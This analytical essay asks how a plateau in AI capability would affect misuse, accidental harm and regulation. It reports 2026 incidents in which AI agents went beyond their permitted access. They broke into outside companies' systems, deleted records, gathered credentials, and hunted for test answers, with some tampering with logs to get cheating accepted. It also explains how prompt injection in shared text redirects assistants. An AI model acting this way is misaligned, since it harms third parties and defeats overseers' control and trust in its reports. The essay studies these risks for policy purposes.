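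The participants' experience supports this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

A plateau that began in late 2026 would start with better models than those in the trial, and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. Still, it suggests a difference between biology and cyberattacks. A thousand cheap copies of a model can do the work of many skilled people in a cyberattack, but a novice in a laboratory still has to do the physical work alone. Falling prices should therefore increase cyberattacks sooner, while the biological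 risk would depend more on how many people tried and how much practice they got.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Some attackers don't need a capable model of their own, because they can misuse their victim's. An assistant that reads email, web pages or shared documents may be reading text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. A language model receives its user's request and the stranger's text as the same kind of input, so it sometimes follows the hidden instructions. Training can make this rarer, but no known method rules it out. Rehberger and Willison feared that companies were learning to accept this weakness.

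How much harm a deceptive message can do depends mainly on what the assistant is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarises documents might give its user a misleading summary, while one that can also open private files and send messages might pass a company's secrets to an outsider. During a plateau, businesses would keep giving assistants more access while they remained vulnerable to such messages. Because copies of a model share its faults, a message that worked against one company's assistant might well work against thousands of others.

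Companies can limit the damage by not letting an assistant that reads outside messages open confidential files, or by requiring a person to approve any payment. These restrictions work even when the model obeys the wrong instruction, so they are more dependable than training it to be suspicious. But they make the assistant less useful.

### Defenders get a target that stops moving

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread an "adaptation buffer". In that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which only a few very large projects can reach, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Controlling a fixed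 level gets harder every year because smaller and smaller developers can reach it. Compute thresholds have the same problem.

Toner therefore rejects any attempt to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, because it would require more and more surveillance and still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a related argument that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck once someone has published the weights. Toner does support temporarily delaying the spread of a new capability and improving forecasting, since either would lengthen the buffer.

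A plateau would stop new capabilities from appearing, but it wouldn't give defenders more time before existing ones spread. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace a vulnerable computer system, and open-weight models trail the frontier by six months. If progress continues, by the time the hospital finishes, attackers have models two and a half years more advanced than those it planned for. In a plateau, the hospital is still exposed for two and a half years, but its new system then matches the threat.

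Software defenders also have an advantage because a model with fixed abilities can find only a limited number of the flaws in a program. If the program's makers run that model first and fix what it finds, an attacker with the same model will find much less. This works best for large companies that maintain their own code. The makers would have to keep searching, because new code brings new flaws, and projects that adopted coding agents ended up with more code warnings than before.

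Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. During a plateau, the gang would have fewer new abilities to exploit, but it would have years to study the same models and defences.

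While AI progress continues, defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have only older ones. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink near a performance ceiling, though large companies could still run many more copies than most attackers. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the capability favours attack or defence. A software company can fix its program and send the fix to every user, but nobody can do the same for the human body. Even an excellent model might not find a treatment for a harmful agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

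### Which defences could be ready in time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by where they act in the chain of events through which AI causes harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers and governments can act on the first two steps by changing which models exist and who can have them. Adaptation means acting on the later steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might be a credible threat of prosecution, better detection tools and spare equipment.

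The table sorts some common proposals this way, including several from Toner's list. The times are rough judgements of how long each would take if governments and companies started promptly.

| Measure | Type | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what staff and AI assistants can open or change | Defence | Weeks to months |
| Keep separate backups and rehearse recovery | Remedy | Months |
| Deliver browser and phone updates faster | Defence | Months |
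| Stockpile masks and other protective equipment | Remedy | One to two years |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA in every major supplier country | Avoidance | Several years |
| Replace outdated systems in hospitals and utilities | Defence | Five to ten years |
| Develop vaccines or antivirals that work against many viruses | Remedy | A decade or more, with no guarantee |

If frontier models stopped improving and open-weight models caught up within a year, probably only the first three measures would be ready. A five-year plateau would be long enough to build stockpiles and perhaps to put DNA screening in place. Screening would protect against both novices and experts because it doesn't depend on which model they used. Five years might not be long enough to replace the old hospital systems, and the plateau could easily end before anyone had a universal flu vaccine.

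Defenders need interim protections while they complete slow projects. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner for eight years, for example, can disconnect it from the internet this month. Toner's limited delays would help most with projects of intermediate length. If developers held back a dangerous model's weights for an extra year, a country could finish stockpiling masks before the model spread, but the hospital would still be years away from replacing its scanner.

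## Whether systems below human level can do severe harm

AI systems can also do damage that nobody intends. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into computers they had no permission to enter, although none of those agents could do the full range of skilled work unsupervised.

Large-scale damage doesn't require much intelligence. In 2017 NotPetya, malware with no AI in it, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, though most of the companies it hit rebuilt their systems and carried on. It is less clear whether AI that stays below human level could do irreversible harm, either in one disaster or through years of smaller failures.

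### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

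Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so days of further attacks were pointless even as a way to cheat for a higher score.

OpenAI wrote the main account of the incident, with advice from outside security companies. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that some tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted.

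A month earlier, on 19 June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It retrieved some data that wasn't public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything. Australia's defence minister said the site held only aggregated figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Government staff learned of the breach from OpenAI, then confirmed that the site had the weakness OpenAI described.

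Anthropic's models broke into real systems in four incidents. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic identified all four incidents in its own records and has agreed to let METR investigate them.

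A testing company called Irregular had made the same mistake in tests for Meta and Google. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a press report that Meta's Muse Spark broke into an unnamed company and changed its internal system. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May but stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Meta and Google confirmed the breaches, and Irregular confirmed that its mistake had caused them.

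### Good at attacking, bad at the task

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were failing at their work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. When an agent couldn't find a legitimate answer, it looked for another way to score.

This cause would persist through a plateau because companies would keep assigning models tasks beyond their ability, often without knowing which tasks those were. Developers could train agents to give up sooner, but agents that give up easily are harder to sell.

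OpenAI's agents didn't have to be reliable, because a break-in only has to succeed once. They sustained an attack for days in July, yet in October they still finished fewer than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent can therefore start something harmful on its own initiative well before it can do most jobs.

It is less clear that anyone lost control of the agents in a lasting way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel's report uses "loss of control" to describe when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for 11 days in July, but it began stopping them on the day an alarm alerted its staff.

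Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case is a reason to doubt this, because that agent had been asked to look up health spending. But the agent's safeguards were weaker than those of a public product.

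Some of the restraint may have been luck. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it concluded its targets were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most runs.

One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Amodei expects worse within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports his warning that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If AI capability stopped improving before models that capable existed, his forecast would lose its main premise, though many more people would eventually be able to run models like those of July.

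### Christiano's two failures

Not every path to severe harm runs through a dramatic attack. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two slower ones.

In one scenario, powerful AI would help organisations use trial and error to improve whatever they measure, whether or not the measure still meant anything. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. People would notice such problems and add new rules, but eventually the AI systems would mislead them faster than they could respond.

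An AI system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well in training, because good performance gets it deployed. Training might therefore produce such systems by accident. They would behave well until some shock, such as a war, gave them an opportunity or caused many automated systems to fail together.

| Step in Christiano's account | Could it happen in a plateau? |
|---|---|
| Organisations use AI to raise numbers they can measure | Yes, and it already happens |
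| The numbers drift away from what people want, and people patch the rules | Yes |
| AI misleads people faster than they can notice and respond | **Needs more able AI**, except in narrow areas such as holding attention |
| People can no longer steer society | **Needs more able AI** |
| Training produces systems that seek access and influence | Yes, in a crude form |
| Those systems behave well for years to gain trust | **Needs more able AI** |
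| Organisations give them important work | Yes |
| A shock makes many systems fail together | Yes |
| People can't restore control afterwards | **Needs more able AI**, or very deep dependence |

OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which the company began withdrawing within days, is a small example of the drift in measurement.

There is also some evidence of crude influence-seeking. OpenAI reports that some agents in the July incident stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is much less sophisticated than behaving well for years to deceive someone, and an agent whose work loses coherence over long tasks would struggle to carry out such a plan.

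In both of Christiano's stories, people would therefore still be able to respond. Many systems in society would still pursue the wrong targets and could fail together, which would be bad but not obviously permanent.

### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, without being superintelligent. Kasirzadeh calls the risk decisive when it comes from one overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, and accumulative when it comes from many smaller harms that weaken society over time.

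The accumulative path has four steps:

1. AI adds to several problems at once, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, distrust and economic disruption.
2. These problems aggravate one another. Distrust, for instance, makes it harder for a government to respond to a cyberattack.
3. Institutions lose their ability to absorb shocks.
4. A shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it doesn't recover.

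None of these steps requires AI more capable than what would exist during a plateau. A plateau would remove most decisive risks from AI acting on its own, but it might not reduce the accumulative risk, which could grow as AI use spreads.

The argument that smaller harms add up to a severe one is weakest in its assumption that damage keeps accumulating. Suppose AI does 100 units of damage to institutions each year, and they repair 25% of whatever has built up. The damage levels off at 400 units, where yearly repairs equal yearly damage. If they repair only 10%, it levels off at 1,000. In general, the limit is *a*/*r*, where *a* is the yearly damage and *r* is the repair rate. If institutions would collapse at 600 units, they would survive indefinitely at the 25% repair rate but collapse in the ninth year at 10%.

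Institutional damage can't be measured in a single unit, and nobody knows where the threshold is. But the calculation shows why this kind of risk doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, since two societies could use the same model equally heavily and only the one that neglected repairs would fail.

Kasirzadeh describes a hypothetical chain of events. One reason to doubt the last step is that most modern states have recovered from wars, pandemics and financial crises. But those recoveries usually depended on working institutions, which would be lost in the third step.

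### How much of gradual disempowerment survives?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI trying to take it. Economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace people in those roles, the pressure to serve them would weaken.

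| Step in the argument | Could it happen in a plateau? |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people in nearly all work | **Needs more able AI** |
| Wages become a small share of income, and the economy serves people less | **Mostly needs more able AI** |
| Governments depend less on citizens' taxes, labour and consent | Partly |
| AI produces and selects much of culture | Yes |
| Losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | Partly |
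| People can't regain their influence | **Needs more able AI** |

The economic part depends on how easily AI can substitute for human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 for software, which suggests that it can't do so easily. In the simplified model used earlier, suppose AI and people each start with half the income and each earn what they add to output. Then 2.8 times as much AI-written code raises the human share to 96%, because the scarce human work becomes more valuable as code becomes abundant.

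With an elasticity of 2, meaning AI replaces people fairly easily, the same increase in AI output cuts the human share to 37%, and a tenfold increase cuts it to 24%. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1 across most of the economy. AI below human level might reach that in translation or simple customer service but not in most jobs.

This is limited reassurance, because the estimate comes from one industry and the equal starting shares are invented. A high human share could also go to a few skilled reviewers while their former coworkers earn nothing.

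The political part of the argument holds up better if AI stays below human level, because a government doesn't need human-level AI to read everyone's messages. Surveillance once required many informants, who could refuse or change sides. Software may frighten people into silence even if it is often wrong. But that government would still need doctors, engineers and soldiers. Culture is even more exposed, because AI can already write articles and choose what people see, and a chatbot doesn't need to match a competent professional to influence people through flattery.

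Under a plateau, the remaining harms would therefore be less severe than disempowerment. Some governments could become more repressive, and cultural works could be designed more to increase engagement than to benefit readers. But people whose work is still necessary can strike, leave or refuse an order, which makes a permanent loss of influence much less likely.

### Everyone makes the same mistake

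Christiano and Kasirzadeh both allow for a shock that hits many institutions at once. Reliance on a few models could cause one.

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance every year of a serious software failure. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and almost never more than 25, so the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 run the same model and fail only when it does, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year they all do. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but when every hospital fails at once, none can take another's patients.

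Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to four-option questions would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

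*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. This weakens any safeguard in which one model checks another. Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the checker is wrong in 40% of the cases where the first model is wrong, both are wrong in 2% of cases, eight times as many.

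These studies mostly used tests with fixed answers, so they don't show how often agents from different developers would fail together in real work. A plateau would probably make models' errors more alike, since rival developers would converge on the same abilities and many cheap models would learn from the answers of the same large ones.

Institutions that share a supplier can also be exposed to the same failure, even if their models have different weaknesses. Irregular's faulty set-up exposed Anthropic, Meta and Google to the same problem, but this is weak evidence about whether their models make the same errors. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying medical appointments. Most were working again within about a week.

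Clusters of failures do not always have a common cause. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and American air traffic systems, and the US homeland security secretary relayed a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced several of the disruptions to ordinary, unrelated faults, such as a software bug and a router installation.

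### Can people keep correcting the faults?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. They take gradual harms such as inequality and surveillance seriously, but think societies can manage them with familiar tools, much as they made cars and factories safer. On this view, harms from AI below human level are ordinary and visible, and people will correct them.

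The incidents of 2026 support the claim about correction better than the claim about visibility. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't detect the June breach. It learned of the breach from an email it read on 11 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed the agency might never have discovered it otherwise. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, most of which OpenAI found or disclosed months after they happened.

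Warning signs can also reach the wrong people. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the agents' activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

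According to Information Age, OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records to find the incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. It could do this only because it had the records. If somebody ran a similar open-weight agent on a rented computer, there might be nobody to notify the victim.

Developers corrected a good deal once they knew about the faults. Irregular fixed its set-up. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high, and a simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet.

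Anthropic's understanding improved more slowly. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It couldn't identify a single root cause, even though it had built the models and could inspect them. A hospital that rents one of these models would know far less about why it failed.

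Those who fear slow failure reply that correction stops working when people come to depend on a system faster than they come to understand it. A plateau helps with understanding, because people can study a fault for years in a model that hardly changes. But an institution also has to be able to stop using the system while somebody repairs it.

OpenAI could halt its tests because nobody's medical care depended on them. A hospital that had run its appointments and prescriptions through one model for ten years would find it much harder to stop using the model, especially if its staff had lost the skill to do the work themselves. Its managers might know what was wrong and keep the system running anyway, because switching it off would do more harm that day. If enough institutions were in that position, the repair rate would be low, and damage could accumulate even if the model never became more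 capable.

The dispute therefore depends on whether institutions can operate without a faulty system while it is repaired. If they can, these harms will probably remain ordinary, though unpleasant. If they can't, AI below human level could contribute to a collapse even though it couldn't plan one. The incidents of 2026 don't settle this, because few essential services depended on agents at the time. A hospital could test its dependence by switching the model off for a day, but the result might be very different ten years into a plateau in AI capability, when the hospital may rely on the model more.

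## What happens to regulation and political attention

If AI capability plateaued, voters and politicians might lose interest in AI. A government would then be less likely to require, for example, that hospitals show every year that they can work for a day without their AI systems. But a plateau would also give lawmakers time to study the technology before it changed again.

### Leicht's warning

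Leicht's 2024 essay describes how a plateau could weaken regulation. The argument has four steps:

1. Striking new abilities and new kinds of harm become rare, so politicians feel less need for rules.
2. Companies push harder to remove safeguards, arguing that this would get progress moving again.
3. Earlier warnings about rapidly growing danger seem to have been wrong.
4. Politicians stop trusting the people who gave those warnings and dismiss their new proposals too.

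The third step depends on how people phrase their warnings. A stall in progress can prove a dated warning wrong, but not a warning that AI will be dangerous if it gains a certain ability. Many of the best-known warnings of 2026 included dates. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Amodei expected far worse incidents within a year. If a plateau began in early 2027, both forecasts would look foolish by 2028, even if the danger was real but further off. Leicht therefore advises campaigners to hedge their predictions and say openly that progress might stall.

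### The slowdown scare of 2025

The closest thing to a test of how an apparent slowdown affects political attention came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many people. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reported that within a week the general view was that AI was approaching its limits. Transformer disagreed, because GPT-5's time horizon fitted METR's existing trend, but feared that policymakers would believe it and see less need to prepare.

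David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, soon wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. His argument closely matches Leicht's third step.

The disappointment over GPT-5 doesn't explain the government's policy, which came earlier. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Sacks and two others wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, which came out on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5. Sacks used the apparent slowdown to defend an approach he already supported.

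Companies also lobby against rules when there is no slowdown. In the week after the launch, a technology trade association urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to oppose five AI bills, including SB 53, which covers frontier developers. But Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that the number of people lobbying the federal government on AI had been climbing since 2023, while models were improving quickly. The number passed 3,500 in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

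Newsom signed SB 53 that September anyway, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Congress hadn't lost interest in AI either. In the same week as the gloomy headlines, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta over a scandal that didn't depend on any new capability. Reuters had found internal rules that let Meta's chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

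The episode is therefore some evidence that a stall discredits warnings, but little evidence that it stops regulation. It is a weak test, because the scare lasted only months and the models kept improving. Five years without a breakthrough could reduce politicians' interest much more.

### Why attention returned in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Whether this concern would survive a plateau in AI capability depends on what caused it, and several possible causes coincided.

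Rapid gains in capability may be one cause of political attention to AI, and a plateau would remove it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, who asked for a way to slow development, to the summer's unsettling leaps in ability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some bills it had not endorsed before.

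The break-ins have also drawn political attention. The petition followed the attack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the interest in Congress to fears that developers were losing control of their models. Agents could keep causing such incidents even if models stopped improving, so this attention could last. But people close to the negotiations said that a Senate bill owed more to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that self-improving models could cause human extinction. Such warnings would persuade fewer people during a plateau.

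Many voters were also angry about data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The pollsters asked about both together, so the figure doesn't separate concern about the models from concern about electricity bills.

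Federal interest in AI safety existed before the July attack, which probably strengthened it. A Democrat and a Republican had published a joint draft bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government had also restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and it lifted those limits on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Democrats' victory in November doesn't prove that voters wanted AI regulation, because voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war in a Gallup poll described in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

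All this attention had not produced a federal safety law by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can veto their bills, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. So if interest faded in 2027, the main federal loss would be laws that Congress might otherwise have passed. State and European laws would remain in force, though the agencies that enforce them could lose staff and money.

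### What regulators could do with the time

The opposite argument is that regulators lack evidence, and a plateau would let them collect it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses the "evidence dilemma" identified in the *International AI Safety Report*. If governments act too early, they may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. On a plateau, evidence about this year's models would still be useful next year, so regulators would learn more by waiting.

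The institutions needed to regulate AI take years to build, as California's experience shows. LaCasse reports that Newsom signed two further laws in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents in January 2029 would complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those of December 2026, and auditors would keep needing new tests. If capability plateaued, the models they audited would be similar to those they had learned to audit.

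Standards and case law would benefit in the same way. A committee that takes three years to agree on a test for medical AI could publish it while it was still relevant, and a judge could rule on a product people were still using.

This argument is compatible with Leicht's, because experts can learn while politicians lose interest. Leicht's remedy is to give government offices the staff, tools and access to follow the field themselves, whatever direction it takes. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Leicht made the same case for a federal bill in 2026, arguing that passing it would at least start to build that capacity in the federal government. In exchange, states would no longer be able to strengthen their own frontier safety rules.

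### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects the regulation of any new technology. Early on, a government could change the technology cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

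During a plateau, knowledge of AI models would improve faster than usual because the models would change little, but each year more hospitals, banks and offices would depend on them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists this dependence among the developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse.

An invented example compares the cost of passing a rule now with the cost of waiting. Suppose a manual fallback for an AI system costs $10,000 at installation but $100,000 to add later. Companies have 10,000 systems now and will have 50,000 in four years, the same fivefold growth as in the earlier example. A rule passed today would cost $1.4 billion, with $1 billion for the existing systems and $400 million for the 40,000 new ones. A rule passed in four years would cost $5 billion.

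The early rule might turn out to be useless, and companies would then spend $1.4 billion on it and another $5 billion on its replacement. On these figures, waiting is cheaper only if the early rule has more than a 72% chance of being useless. A requirement to have some way of working without AI is unlikely to prove useless, so a government should probably impose it early. A detailed rule about how developers must train their models easily could, and a plateau would be a good time to wait and learn before imposing one.

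### How a computing threshold ages

Several laws use the number of operations in a model's training to identify which models need special care. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. An advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training whether the law will apply.

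The trouble is that algorithms improve, so the same capability needs less computation each year. If the saving is threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would need the following amounts:

| Years later | Operations needed | Above the EU line of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
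| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |

The model would fall below the California and New York thresholds almost at once and the European threshold after about two years and one month. At the top of Barnett's range, a 60-fold saving each year, it would fall below the European threshold in less than seven months.

While AI progress continues, it matters less that models below the regulatory threshold can match older abilities, because the most capable models stay above it. If progress plateaus, a new developer could match the best models in the world without crossing the threshold. Lawmakers could keep lowering it, but each cut would bring in more small developers and more harmless models.

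Other parts of these laws also assume that new models keep arriving. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a company that kept selling the same model would publish fewer reports. A reworked federal bill, described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If capability plateaued, auditors might find very little to report, but the bill's broader incident-reporting requirement would still be useful.

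Some objections to AI laws also assume that AI will keep improving quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, criticised a proposal to block state AI laws for three years by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years would be a less significant delay if models had stopped improving. But in the earlier example, AI use more than triples in that time, so states would still have a good reason to object.

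### Other ways to decide who needs rules

Lawmakers can tie rules to how people use AI. A rule for AI in hiring applies whether the model took 10^26 operations to train or a thousandth of that, and it covers more systems as more employers adopt them. This approach suits a plateau in capability, when most of the change is in adoption. It is weak against misuse, because criminals don't register as users in a regulated field.

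Lawmakers can also tie rules to the size of the developer. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test alone would keep covering these companies as training gets cheaper, but it would miss a small company that published an equally dangerous model for free.

A third approach is to test what each model can do. A law covering any model that can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software would still cover such models if training became cheaper. But regulators would need reliable tests, and someone to run them on models from developers who might not cooperate. Toner's point about fixed levels of capability applies here too, since more developers would reach the level every year.

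OpenAI wants federal rules based on capability that apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. In 2026, the companies with the most capable systems were much the same as the best-resourced ones. After a few years of plateau, developers with modest resources would have caught up, and lawmakers would have to choose between regulating every developer with that level of capability and exempting the small ones.

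### Where the law stands

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission change the computing threshold, or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. The Commission could therefore adapt the rules to a plateau if it stayed interested enough to use these powers.

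The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If models keep improving quickly, very different systems will be in use by then. If they stall, the main drawback of the delay will be that more companies will have installed systems designed without the rules in mind.

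American AI law comes mostly from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report one. OpenAI groups both with SB 315, an Illinois measure it also supports. Illinois already has a law on how AI is used, which since January 2026 has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

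The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September covers auditors inside and outside the companies, but it is voluntary. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will remain the standard companies must meet, because Democrats generally want federal rules to add to state laws rather than replace them.

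| Law or agreement | What it depends on | Likely effect on a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable models | Training computation, or a decision by the Commission | Weaken unless the Commission adapts them |
| EU high-risk duties | How an organisation uses AI | Cover more systems as adoption grows |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training computation, with extra duties for large developers | Keep covering the 2026 leaders but miss cheaper rivals |
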